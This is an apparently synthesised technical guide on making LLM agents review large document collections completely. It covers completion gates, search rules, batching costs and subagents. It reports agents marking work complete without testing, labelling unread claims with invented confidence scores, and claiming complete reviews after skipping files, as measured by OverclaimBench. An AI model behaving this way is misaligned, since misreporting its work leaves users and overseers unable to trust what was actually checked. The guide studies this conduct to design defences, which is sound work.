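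The null values distinguish unread contracts from those without the clause. If `clause_found` started as false, every contract the agent skipped would appear to lack the clause.

In Anthropic's design, though, the agent that does the work also changes a feature's status from false to true. According to another summary of the post, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, agents often marked features complete without testing them from end to end, for instance after testing individual pieces of code while the interface was broken. A separate check is therefore needed to confirm that the agent carried out the listed test steps.

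### Code that refuses to let the agent stop

In most harnesses, a run ends when the model stops calling tools. A completion gate is code that runs at that moment and decides whether the agent may finish. For the contracts, it could work as follows:

1. The model stops calling tools or announces that it has finished.
2. The gate compares the item list with the results file and collects the numbers of all contracts without a valid record.
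3. If any are missing, the gate starts another turn with a message such as "37 contracts have no valid record", followed by their numbers.
4. If none are missing, the run ends.

The gate's reliability depends on how it defines a valid record. If the agent found a clause, the record should quote it, and the gate can search the contract's text for the quotation. If the agent found no clause, there is nothing to quote, so the gate should check the harness's log to confirm that the file tool returned the whole contract to the model. The agent must not be able to edit that log.

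Ren, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Design Anything, Design at Scale*, tested a gate on design projects that each required 24 files, such as images, documents and slides. Their harness links every requested file to the steps that produce it. When the model stops, code checks whether those steps have finished and produced the right kind and number of files, then starts another turn that tells the model what is left to do. The researchers compared this with two simpler versions on 19 projects, using the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

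| When the model stops | Files delivered | Requirements met | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run ends | 73.9% | 57.5% | $0.48 |
| A general prompt asks it to keep working | 96.9% | 75.3% | $1.30 |
| The full harness names the missing files | 96.1% | 90.4% | $0.43 |

A requirement counted as met only if it held in every file it applied to. With no gate, six of the 19 runs delivered less than half of their files, while no run with either kind of follow-up fell that short. Simply telling the model to continue therefore worked as well as the full harness for the number of files delivered, but it cost three times as much. Some of the full harness's advantage on requirements probably comes from its permanent record of the brief and its planning tools, which the simpler versions lacked.

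Stronger agents may deliver nearly every file without this gate. In the same paper, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol delivered 98.1% of the files across the benchmark's 228 tasks, slightly more than the gated harness with the same model (97.3%). But it met only 78.1% of the requirements, compared with 92.5% for the gated harness.

Other evidence for gates is more limited. *StructAgent* (2026) describes an agent that had to fill in the host city of three conferences for each of seven years. It claimed to be done with 8 of the 21 cells filled, but a separate check kept the task open until all 21 were filled. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), an agent that had to convince a judge before stopping succeeded on 89% of 35 tasks. The judge was the same model as the agent, with a separate prompt and context. The agent succeeded on fewer tasks when it could stop without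 convincing the judge, but the researchers ran each version only once.

### Whether a gate encourages false ticks

An agent that can't stop until every entry is complete can easily get around that rule by marking them all complete. The worry is reasonable, since Hadfield's agent did shallower work to get through a list of 25 security audits even though no gate forced it to finish. None of these experiments compared how many entries were falsely marked complete with and without a gate, so they don't show how large the effect is.

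Ren and colleagues' results are indirect evidence that the agents didn't produce the extra files just to satisfy the gate, because the share of requirements met rose along with the number of files. It rose by 18 points even with the general prompt. Their gate also checks what the tools have produced and ignores the model's reports of its own progress, so falsely ticking off an item is not enough to pass.

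Fake or careless content can pass a check that only counts files. One project asked for 14 files for an animation about two otters who swap matching cases. The gated harness delivered all 14, but in the final image the otters had not returned the cases. Codex, which had no gate, also got credit for all 14, although it used the same image for two different parts of the action. In the contracts job, an agent could likewise produce 1,000 records but copy some of them from a neighbouring contract. Searching each contract for the clause quoted in its record would catch the copying unless both contracts used the same wording.

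A gate that uses a model as its judge can also let failed work through, especially if the agent can resubmit it. Zhang, Xu and Chen tested a judge that read up to eight of the most recent messages and had no access to the shop's database. It rejected 83 of 137 failed tasks (61%) and wrongly rejected 16 of 92 successful ones (17%). That judge ran only once, after the work ended. If an agent could keep resubmitting the same failed work and the judge's errors were independent, the work would have a 39% chance of passing on the first attempt, 63% within two attempts and more than 75% within three. The judge should therefore see the underlying records as well as the agent's account of them, and the harness should limit the number of attempts.

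The agent also needs a way to report that it can't complete an item. If contract C-0733 is password-protected and the gate accepts only "clause found" or "no clause", the agent can either loop forever or invent an answer. Ren and colleagues' harness pauses when a question needs the user's input and can end a run as unsuccessful if there is no progress. For the contracts, the gate could accept "could not read" when the log contains a matching error from the file tool, and pause for a person if more than, say, 20 contracts have that status.

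## Choosing between search rules, batches and reading every item

Once the contracts are on a list, someone has to decide how the agent will look through them. It can write search rules, such as a set of phrases, and have code apply them to every file. It can also read the contracts, either in batches of several per model call or one per call. Rules use almost no tokens per contract, but the model never reads the contracts that don't match them. Reading every contract takes at least 10 million tokens.

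### Rules and full reading compared

The most direct comparison is MExAS, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026. They adapted ten datasets whose documents were already labeled, so they could calculate exact recall. The datasets range from 4,676 clinical notes to 290,956 pairs of short texts. One task was to find programs that a coding competition had rejected, and another was to find passages from court opinions that cited a particular case, with the citation masked.

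The researchers drew ten random halves of each collection and ran every agent once on each half, or 100 runs per agent. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra worked in Codex and mostly wrote rules. Claude Opus 5.5 worked in Claude Code and used subagents in 99 of its 100 runs, typically more than 50 per run. To save money, the researchers limited these subagents to a cheaper model, Haiku 5.5.

They also gave each agent 100 documents per task, half of them answers, so that it didn't have to search. All three agents had an average F1 score of about 93–94%, where F1 combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). On the half collections, the agents averaged 56% (Sol), 61% (Astra) and 64% (Opus).

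Some of that drop comes from the lower share of answers among the documents. Suppose an agent recognises 93% of answers and wrongly flags 5% of other documents. Among 100 documents, half of them answers, it returns about 47 right and 2 or 3 wrong, so its precision is 95%. Among 1,000 documents with 40 answers, it returns 37 right and 48 wrong, so its precision is 44%, although it judges each document just as well. Recall doesn't depend on the share of answers in this way, so it better measures what the agents lose by having to search. Sol's recall fell from 93% to 63%.

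For comparison, the researchers wrote a script that looped through every document without a search strategy. It sent the documents to GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, in groups of up to 20.

| Agent | Recall | Precision | Tokens used ÷ tokens in the collections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.8% | 64.9% | 0.06 | $36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.6% | 65.0% | 0.08 | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with Haiku 5.5 subagents | 81.9% | 60.9% | 2.56 | $317 |
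| GPT-6 Luna in a plain loop | 80.8% | 43.5% | 1.61 | $29 |

Each cost covers one half of all ten collections, or 76 million tokens of documents. The loop found almost as many answers as Opus for less than a tenth of the price, but more than half of what it returned was wrong. It ran only once per task, while the other rows average ten runs. Results also differed widely between tasks. The loop found 79% of the rejected programs, compared with 96% for Opus, but it found 56% of the court opinions paired with the wrong legal holding, compared with 34% for Opus.

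True precision is probably higher than the table shows, because the original labels contain errors. GPT-6.2 Sol reviewed 1,000 of the three agents' supposed false alarms and attributed 58.5% to mistakes in those labels, though that is one model's judgement.

Sol cost more than the loop despite reading so little, because it is a more expensive model and because an agent sends its whole conversation back to the model on every turn. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed and kept in a cache, and the table's token column leaves this text out. Across the ten tasks, Sol took in 4 million new tokens and 129 million cached ones.

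### Why rules miss answers

An agent that writes search rules usually starts with a sample. In the earlier NLI task, a search for contradictions, Sol printed 295 of the 290,956 documents, each a statement paired with a passage, and wrote rules for clashes in numbers, dates, negation and actions. One rule looked for someone who was asleep in the statement but active in the passage. Sol ran the rules over the whole collection, examined some of the matches, corrected rules that produced false alarms, and repeated this several times. It found 18% of the contradictions. Checking matches helped Sol remove wrong answers, but not discover the kinds of contradiction its rules didn't cover.

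A rule can also test for something that only partly overlaps with what the agent is looking for. In the programming task, 305 of 6,109 programs had failed the competition's tests, which the agents could not see. Sol ran each program on the example inputs in its problem statement and investigated the failures. But 221 of the 305 passed every example, and Sol missed 197 of those.

Opus ran the same examples but told its subagents that passing them was no evidence of correctness, and had them read every program. It returned 214 of the 221. One of these programs was meant to calculate how many four-seat taxis are needed to carry groups of children without splitting a group. It divided the total number of children by four, which gives two taxis for groups of 3, 3 and 2 when they need three. The examples had not exposed this mistake, which the subagents found by reading the code. Opus had higher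 recall but also many false positives, since 207 of the 501 programs it returned had passed the competition's tests. It also averaged $111 per run on this task, compared with $7 for Sol.

In FEVEROUS, a collection of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia, Astra listed the words in each claim that did not appear in the evidence, on the assumption that a false claim would contain something the evidence lacked. One false claim swapped two reviewers' ratings. Both numbers were in the evidence, so the rule filtered the claim out. Astra missed 404 answers in that run, and 269 of them had never reached the model.

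Astra's final script then labelled every unreviewed claim "not refuted" and gave it a confidence between 0.72 and 0.90, depending on how many words matched. The file had a complete entry for each of the 25,252 claims, so a check for missing entries would have found nothing. If an agent uses rules on the contracts, the records should show which contracts a model read and which were only checked by rules.

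Search rules for contracts have the same weakness, since a change-of-control clause may never use the phrase "change of control". The agent can add other wordings once it has seen examples, but if only 5% of contracts contain the clause, a sample of 20 would include just one example on average.

Rules do better where the wording is fairly standard. On CUAD, a collection of clauses from commercial contracts, all three agents found about 91% of the clauses in four categories, including exclusivity and governing law. Of the ten tasks, this is the closest to the contract job, but it is easier. Each document was a single clause already cut out of its contract, and half the collection was only 0.34 million tokens, so the agents could read much of it.

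### What happens as the collection grows

Zhang and colleagues also ran the agents on samples of different sizes. As the sample grew from a tenth of each collection to all of it, average recall fell from 80% to 48% for Sol and from 84% to 53% for Astra, but only from 84% to 81% for Opus.

The Codex agents did not read more when the collection was larger. In the NLI task, Sol read at least half the text of 4,510 documents when it searched a quarter of the collection, but only 1,338 documents when it searched all of it. Opus usually divided the whole collection among subagents, whatever its size. A pilot on 100 contracts can therefore make an agent that writes search rules look much better than it will be on 10,000, because it may read all 100 instead of relying on its rules.

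Opus used keywords on some collections, with mixed results. For a set of clinical trial reports, it kept every report on the list but mostly showed its subagents short excerpts, chosen because they shared words with the medical outcome. It found 97% of the answers while using about half as many tokens as the reports contained. Excerpts worked less well on medical case reports. One subagent saw only the first 7 of 18 sentences that mentioned a low platelet count, and those 7 linked the low count to COVID-19. A passage it didn't see mentioned a drug as another possible cause, and the article was one of the correct answers. Showing excerpts from every item is still safer than dropping items, if the relevant passage has recognisable wording.

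The paper also states that dividing the NLI collection among subagents raised recall from 17.7% to 79.7%, but the two figures come from different agents. Sol in Codex, using rules, scored 17.7%, and Opus in Claude Code with Haiku subagents scored 79.7%. The model, harness and strategy all changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using subagents. Part of the increase came from Opus including answers its subagents had marked as uncertain.

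The Luna loop is better evidence that reading caused the difference in results. It used a weaker model from the same company as Sol, with no orchestrating agent, and found 82% of the contradictions in one half of the collection. Sol averaged 20% across ten halves.

### Whether the agent says its search was incomplete

The Codex agents rarely reported that a search was incomplete, but Opus usually did. The table shows counts from the final messages of each agent's 100 runs on the half collections.

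| Agent | Admitted the result might be incomplete | Mentioned only a limitation of the method | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6 | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72 | 27 | 1 |

One Codex agent reported that "only 6,150 of 145,478 records were individually reviewed", which is what a user needs to know. But all 16 times that Codex agents admitted their search was incomplete were on NLI and FEVEROUS. On the medical case reports, they had seen most of the text of only about one article in a thousand, and they never mentioned that the search was incomplete. The agent that read the most also gave the most warnings, so a missing warning is no reason to trust a rule-based search.

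### How many items to put in one call

If the agent is going to read everything, the next choice is the batch size. Every call has to include the instructions, such as the definition of the clause, some examples and the output format. Putting ten contracts in one call means sending the instructions once instead of ten times, but the model then has to keep the contracts apart, give each enough attention and write ten separate records.

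For short, easy texts, fairly large batches do little harm. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight models label 3,962 tweets in batches of 1 to 1,000. Going from single tweets to batches of 100 cut token costs by more than 80%, and six of the models lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. Two small OpenAI reasoning models lost 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more, and the script collecting their output couldn't read much of it.

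The same experiment tested how many questions a model can answer about each text at once. With ten questions instead of one, seven of the eight models stayed within 2.2 points of their original accuracy. So a company that also wants each contract's governing law and notice period could probably ask for all three in one reading.

Harder tasks need smaller batches. In *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026), three Qwen3 models sorted news articles almost as accurately in batches of fewer than 16 as one at a time. On school mathematics problems, they stayed that accurate only in batches of fewer than 8. In *BatchGEMBA* (2025), which tested models as judges of translation quality, the score of GPT-4o, an older model, fell by 17% when a shortened prompt contained just two translations.

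The number of items seems to matter more than their total length. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested 16 models on simple jobs, such as counting the positive reviews in a list, using only items that every model had judged correctly when given one at a time. The success rate declined slowly up to about 100 items, then fell sharply, and was below 20% for every model at 2,000. Adding filler text that more than doubled the length of each item made little difference.

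These success rates make misjudged items look more common than they were, because a run succeeded only if the final total was exactly right. A model that judges each item correctly 99.9% of the time would get all 1,000 items right in only 37% of runs. The filler was easy to ignore because it repeated the same few sentences and was labeled irrelevant, whereas the clause in a 10,000-token contract could be anywhere.

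Recall matters more than accuracy when the goal is to find rare items. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) had models screen the titles and abstracts of 1,131 papers. GPT-5.4 kept 82.6% of the eligible papers when the full set was split into files of about 100, and 66.8% when it was in one file. Gemini 3 kept 77.2% and 66.1%, respectively.

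The true gap may be smaller, because the researchers verified eligibility only for papers kept by a human screener or one of two file-by-file model runs. A run on the single large file therefore got no credit for eligible papers that only it found. GPT-5.4 did no better in groups of 10 (79.7%), but those groups followed one another in the same conversation, so earlier papers stayed in its context. Two runs with identical settings disagreed on 94 papers, which makes a difference of three points hard to interpret.

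*Batch Size Effects on Mid-2025 State-of-the-Art Large Language Model Performance* describes a similar screening test with up to 790 abstracts per call and ten repeats at each batch size. In that test, GPT-5 mini's recall was stable up to about 150–200 abstracts per call and then dropped sharply, according to *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026).

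### Skipped items and changed answers

Models can also skip items in large batches. When Chen and colleagues asked for an answer to each item as well as the total, models answered only the first few items in 171 of 4,620 runs, almost always with 500 items or more. The model suggested working in smaller batches in only 27 of those 171 runs.

Small batches can fail too if the output format breaks. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) reports that, with 10 texts per prompt, Gemma 4 26B gave unusable responses for 72% of the items in one task and GPT-5.5 for 68% in another. Gemma 4 26B was otherwise among the most useful models for batching, so even a model that usually handles batches well needs a trial run with the actual instructions.

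Even when every item gets an answer, the answer may depend on which other items are in the batch. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small open models judge the same 2,000 items in different random batches of 25. On tasks that called for judgement, such as grading students' short answers, 11–22% of decisions changed with the batch. Rewording the instructions or renaming the items changed at most 8.4%. In one case, a model marked a correct answer as correct when grading it alone, but as only partly correct in two of three batches.

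Overall accuracy hardly changed, because shifts in one direction offset shifts in the other. A company that tested only average accuracy would have seen no problem. On an easier task, deciding whether a review was favourable, only 3–4% of decisions changed.

Hida and colleagues compared giving a model one paper per call with giving it 20, across five literature reviews. Batching changed 6–27% of decisions for Llama 3.3 70B and 1–14% for GPT-5 mini. In the four reviews where relevant papers were a minority, Llama included more papers when it saw them in batches. In the fifth, where about half were relevant, it included fewer. The researchers suggest that the model may tend to include a moderate share of each batch. If so, batching contracts that rarely contain the clause would mainly add false alarms, but this is a guess, because only one of the reviews was balanced.

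Xie and Alanwar had the models judge each batch in nine different orders and took the majority vote, at nine times the cost, but more than half of the changes between batches remained. They recommend giving each ambiguous item its own call, with the shared instructions cached.

Processing one item per call isn't always the most accurate approach. In *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did better with several texts per call than with one in more than half of the configurations. In *SCBO* (2026), which grouped related survey questions together, every batch size beat single questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best with about 8 to 16. Pipal and colleagues suggest that neighbouring texts may help a model distinguish one category from another.

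Reasoning models can also think too long about a single question. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) reports that batches of 15 questions cut the tokens per question from about 3,800 to 840 and improved accuracy. When some questions were asked alone, the model kept repeating itself and second-guessing its answers until the request timed out.

### The token cost of 1,000 contracts

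*PromptPack* (2026), which describes a system for labelling advertisements, gives a formula for the cost of one call:

cost = *p*ₛ*S* + *p*ᵢ*bT* + *p*ₒ*bO*

Here *S* is the length of the instructions, *b* the number of items in the call, *T* the length of an item and *O* the length of its answer, all in tokens. The three prices are for cached instructions, other input and output. Dividing by *b* gives the cost per item:

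cost per item = *p*ₛ*S*/*b* + *p*ᵢ*T* + *p*ₒ*O*

Only the first term shrinks as the batch grows. The model still has to read every contract and write every answer.

Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens, each contract 10,000 and each answer 200. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna prices of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. For the last column, suppose also that cached instructions cost a tenth of the normal input price.

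| Contracts per call | Calls | Instruction tokens | Contract tokens | Output tokens | Cost | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2 million | 10 million | 0.2 million | $1.30 | $1.12 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.2 million | 10 million | 0.2 million | $1.12 | $1.10 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.04 million | 10 million | 0.2 million | $1.10 | $1.10 |

Putting 10 contracts in each call saves 18 cents without caching and 2 cents with it. Going from 10 to 50 saves another 2 cents at most, and each call would then contain half a million tokens of contracts. There is little reason to put more than one document this long in a call. For caching to work, the script should put the identical instructions first and the contract after them.

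Batching saves a much larger share of the input when items are short. With 1,000 tweets of 50 tokens each and the same instructions, batches of 50 would cut the input from 2.05 million tokens to 0.09 million. The Luna loop also had proportionally more overhead on short items. It used four times as many tokens as the source text contained for clinical notes of about 120 tokens, but only 6% more for trial reports averaging 6,400 tokens.

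The table leaves out reasoning, which providers charge as output, but the loop's actual costs include it. Those costs were about 13 cents per million tokens for the trial reports. At that rate, reading the 10 million tokens of contracts would cost about $1.30, or about $26 with a model whose prices are 20 times as high.

Some providers also discount requests that can wait. The PromptPack developers had halved their token costs this way before they started putting several items in a prompt. Providers often call this a "batch" service too, but each item can still have its own call.

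### How to choose

For a new collection, the choice can go in this order:

1. If code can determine the answer exactly, use a rule. Finding every contract with an end date before 2027 needs no model if the company's register has a reliable date field.
2. Otherwise, multiply the number of tokens in the collection by the price of a cheap model. If the company can afford that amount, have the model read everything.
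3. Give long or ambiguous items their own calls. For short, clear ones, start with batches of 10 to 25 and run a few hundred items both ways, including some known answers. Compare the individual decisions as well as the average accuracy.
4. Tell the cheap model to flag an item whenever it is in doubt, and add any items that match a search rule.
5. Have a stronger model read each flagged item in full, in a separate call.
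6. If reading everything is too expensive, use rules to select excerpts from every item before using them to drop whole items. Record which items no model has read.

For most collections of a few thousand documents, this leads to having a cheap model read every document and a stronger model check the ones it flags. Suppose the cheap model performs on the contracts as Luna did on average in MExAS. It would find about 40 of the 50 clauses and flag 93 contracts in total. The stronger model would then read 0.93 million tokens instead of 10 million and could remove most of the 53 false alarms.

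However, the stronger agent could not recover the 10 clauses that the cheap model missed, and it might reject a few real ones. If it kept 95% of the real clauses that the cheap model found, the final list would have 38 of them. Zhang and colleagues propose adding a stronger agent in this way, but they did not test it.

The first model should therefore flag doubtful contracts too. As an illustration, if it flagged 200 contracts and caught 46 of the clauses, the second model would read 2 million tokens and keep about 44. A model that flags more doesn't necessarily miss less. In Figalová and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 kept 63% of all the papers it screened in files of about 100 and still found fewer of the eligible ones than GPT-5.4, which kept less than half. Before the full run, it is worth testing the first model's instructions on contracts that a lawyer has already reviewed, including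 some with unusual wording, and revising them until the model flags nearly all of the known clauses.

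## Whether to use subagents, and what they change

An agent that has to read 1,000 contracts can go through the batches itself or hand them to subagents. In October 2026 Anthropic released a feature that lets one agent start hundreds of others. Later that month, its *Building agents* (2026) advised developers to remove subagents they didn't need. Both can make sense, because they concern different kinds of work. For large reviews, the best evidence comes from OverclaimBench, the set of tests in which Smyth and colleagues compared agents' reports with what the agents had read.

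### Five reviews that fit in one context window

OverclaimBench consists of five review jobs, each of which ends with a one-page brief. The researchers planted 15 defects in the files.

| Job | Files | Tokens | Defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 17,000 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Review of an infrastructure setup | 100 | 54,000 | 1 | A fraud alarm's response is switched off |
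| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 100,000 | 4 | A batch request checks permission only for the first account |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 381,000 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Planning a software team's next sprint | 519 | 133,000 | 3 | A backup job fails but reports success |

The proof review takes up 76% of the smallest context window among the eight commercial models, and the other jobs take up 27% or less. Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

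A file counted as touched if at least one line found in no other file appeared in the tool output of the model or one of its subagents. This test is lenient because an agent that saw one such line from each of the 240 proofs would get credit for all of them. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each final report with the list of touched files. The agents had been asked in their prompts to explain how they scoped their review, so they had an obvious place to mention any gap.

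| Outcome | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left files untouched and admitted a gap | 152 | 77% |
| Left files untouched and did not mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Left files untouched but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). The researchers call a report misleading if the agent omitted this gap or claimed that the review was complete. By this definition, 622 of the 774 reports (80.4%) were misleading. The rate by model ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

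Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Training against false claims has not solved the problem. In training, OpenAI rewarded its o3 model for admitting failure on impossible tasks, but the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

### What changed when agents had to delegate

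In those runs, the agents could choose whether to use subagents. Claude Sonnet 5 used them in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44, while Opus 5 and the GPT models never did. The choice also varied from job to job, so comparing runs with and without subagents would not show what the subagents contributed.

Smyth and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with 1,200 new runs of six models on the same five jobs. In half of the runs, they prompted the agent to give subagents substantial parts of the work and combine their findings itself. In the other half, they prompted it to do everything itself. All the agents complied.

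With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, of lines read from 67.0% to 87.3%, and of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. All three measures rose for every model. The table shows the figures without and with subagents, and its last column is calculated from the paper's results.

| Model | Lines read | Defects reported | Misleading reports per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
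| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58% → 83% | 28% → 54% | 45 → 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87% → 99% | 70% → 96% | 21 → 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% → 98% | 55% → 76% | 37 → 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68% → 87% | 45% → 59% | 58 → 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% → 72% | 41% → 51% | 70 → 64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% → 86% | 62% → 83% | 45 → 24 |

Reading more lines probably accounts for most of the extra defects reported. If reported defects had grown only in proportion to the lines read, the figure would have reached about 65%, close to the actual 69.6%.

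### Fewer misleading reports, but a larger share of the incomplete reviews

Subagents also changed what the agents told the user. Here are the outcomes of all 1,200 runs:

| Outcome | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 258 | 405 |
| Admitted a gap | 66 | 12 |
| Did not mention the gap | 69 | 85 |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 207 | 98 |
| Total | 600 | 600 |

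With subagents, misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, or from 46% to about 31% of all runs. But the misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% (276 of 342) to 93.8% (183 of 195). Subagents made incomplete reviews much rarer, but the number of honest admissions fell even faster, from 66 to 12.

The share of all runs matters more when deciding how to set up a job, and it favours subagents. Someone who already has a report that mentions no gap needs to know how often such reports follow a complete review. Without subagents, 258 of 534 did (48%), compared with 405 of 588 with subagents (69%). Such a report deserves more trust if the agent used subagents, but about three in ten still fail to mention an untouched file. Sonnet 5 is an exception to the overall improvement, since it gave misleading reports slightly more often with subagents than without.

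The experiment doesn't explain why admissions became so rare. One possible reason is that an orchestrator may see only the subagents' answers and not know what they skipped, while an agent that works alone has a record in its context of every file it opened. Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 system card, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Subagents may also have mostly completed the reviews whose gaps the agent would have admitted, so that the reviews left incomplete were mostly those whose gaps it would have hidden. In either case, the list of unread files should come from code that checks the tool records, because the orchestrator's summary is unreliable.

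### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment shows that telling these agents to delegate made their reviews more thorough, but not that splitting the work among context windows was the reason. The experiment didn't hold the amount of computation equal, and the delegating agents read 30% more lines. A single agent might have been as thorough if the harness had had it make a second pass.

The experiment also didn't test a single agent with an item list and a completion gate. Judging by Ren and colleagues' design projects, a gate might achieve part of the same gain without subagents. Subagents don't replace a gate either, since 195 of the 600 runs that delegated still left a file untouched.

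The overall rates apply to difficult reviews. The researchers used large collections with nested folders and scattered evidence, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the problem. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. With only 15 defects, a few unusual ones could shift the averages. All six models in the second experiment now have successors, some of which delegate without being told to, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in MExAS.

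A fresh context window also doesn't ensure that a model reads carefully. In a separate check, Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off on a single defective proof. In the runs that approved the proof, the model had restated the faulty step in its correct form, apparently describing the proof it expected to see. A subagent with just one contract could similarly see the words "change of control", assume the usual right to terminate, and overlook that this clause rules termination out.

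### The test with 70 hidden bugs

A much larger difference appeared in a test that Anthropic used to demonstrate dynamic workflows, in which an agent writes a script that starts other agents and collects their results. 杨 (2026) reports in *Claude 管理智能体新增动态工作流*, for the Chinese news site DoNews, that Anthropic hid 70 bugs in a codebase of 116,000 lines. A single agent found 14 to 27 of them per run (20–39%), while a workflow consistently found 66 (94%).

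The codebase was probably too large for one agent to read comfortably. The code in OverclaimBench averages eight or nine tokens per line, so 116,000 lines would come to about a million tokens. That would fill the context window of most of the models Smyth and colleagues tested, leaving little or no room for the agent's own work. A single agent would have had to search for likely places or keep summarising what it had read.

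The DoNews report doesn't say whether the single agent and the workflow had the same token budget. It also doesn't name the model or give the number of runs or false alarms. If the workflow used 20 times as many tokens, a fair comparison would give the single agent 20 runs, or one run 20 times as long.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each run of the single agent has a 29% chance of finding any given one of the 70 bugs, which gives about 20 bugs per run. If the runs were independent, nine of them would together find 70 × (1 − 0.71⁹), or about 67 bugs, as many as the workflow found. Tal and colleagues' repeated scans showed that real runs of one model overlap more than independent runs would, so nine runs would probably find fewer than 67 bugs, but likely more than the 27 found in the best single run.

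The test is still good evidence that a workflow finds far more bugs than one ordinary run, and many users are choosing between those two. It can't show how much of the difference came from dividing the work and how much came from extra computation.

### What subagents cost

Subagents can save tokens, despite their reputation for using a lot of them, because they largely avoid resending a long conversation on every turn. When a single agent opens its fiftieth contract, the model processes the previous 49 again. Subagents do use extra tokens elsewhere, since each one needs its own copy of the instructions and any background information, and the orchestrator has to read the answers.

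Suppose an agent has to read 50 contracts of 10,000 tokens each, the harness's instructions take 5,000 tokens, and cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, as before. The last column converts the input into the number of full-price tokens that would cost the same. The table leaves out output and the orchestrator's work.

| Method | Input tokens sent | Cost in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|
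| One agent, opening one contract per turn | 13.0 million | 1.76 million |
| One agent, opening ten contracts per turn | 1.5 million | 0.61 million |
| 50 subagents, one contract each | 1.0 million | 0.78 million |

If the single agent opens one contract per turn, it costs more than twice as much as the subagents. If it opens ten at a time, it costs slightly less than they do, but it still ends up with half a million tokens of contracts in its context.

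The comparison changes if every subagent needs the same background. If each contract refers to the same 40,000-token set of standard terms, 50 subagents would read 2 million tokens of them in total, while a single agent would read the set once. Giving each subagent five or ten contracts reduces this repetition. Each subagent may also need only the two pages of standard terms that deal with ownership.

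Users can also end up with more agents than they meant to start. *Dynamic workflows* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic changed the word that triggers workflows in Claude Code from "workflow" to "ultracode" because the ordinary word was launching large numbers of agents. *Dynamic Workflows in Claude Managed Agents* (Digital Matters, 2026) warns that in Anthropic's hosted version, workflows are on by default once a developer moves an agent to the newest settings, so the agent can start one without being asked. The developer can instruct the agent to describe its plan and wait for approval, but the service doesn't enforce this. The developer pays for every agent's tokens plus $0.08 per session-hour, and can set a spending limit only when creating the session.

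### What a subagent doesn't know

In a dynamic workflow, each new agent starts with a clean context and, as Vonk notes, sees only the prompt that the script gives it. The other 999 contracts therefore don't clutter its context, but anything useful that the user said earlier is also missing.

A user might mention at the start that the buyer is acquiring the company's parent, so clauses about indirect changes of ownership count too. A single agent might lose this point after compaction and get the later contracts wrong. If an orchestrator leaves it out of the subagents' prompt, the subagents will apply the wrong definition to all 1,000 contracts. But that error is consistent, and the user can find it by reading one prompt, so it is worth checking the prompt and the answers for a few known contracts before starting the other subagents.

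The user also has fewer chances to correct a workflow once it is running. According to Digital Matters, an orchestrator can send follow-up questions to ordinary subagents, but not to the agents in one of Anthropic's hosted workflows, and the server archives those agents when the run ends. A subagent that finds an ambiguous clause should therefore return the full wording and its doubts, not just "no".

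Some findings depend on several items. One contract may define "affiliate", and another may use that definition in its change-of-control clause. A subagent that sees only the second contract can't interpret the clause correctly. In OverclaimBench, the evidence for some defects was also spread over several files, but the agents still reported more defects overall when they delegated. The paper doesn't show whether delegating helped as much with those defects as with defects in a single file. Related documents should go to the same subagent where possible, which is another reason to list an agreement and its amendments as one item.

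### Subagents compared with skills

Developers can also give a single agent instructions as skills. A skill is a folder with instructions for a particular kind of task and often some scripts. The agent normally sees only a short description of each skill, then loads the full instructions when it needs them and follows them in its own context window. A subagent can also follow the same instructions in a new context window and return only the result.

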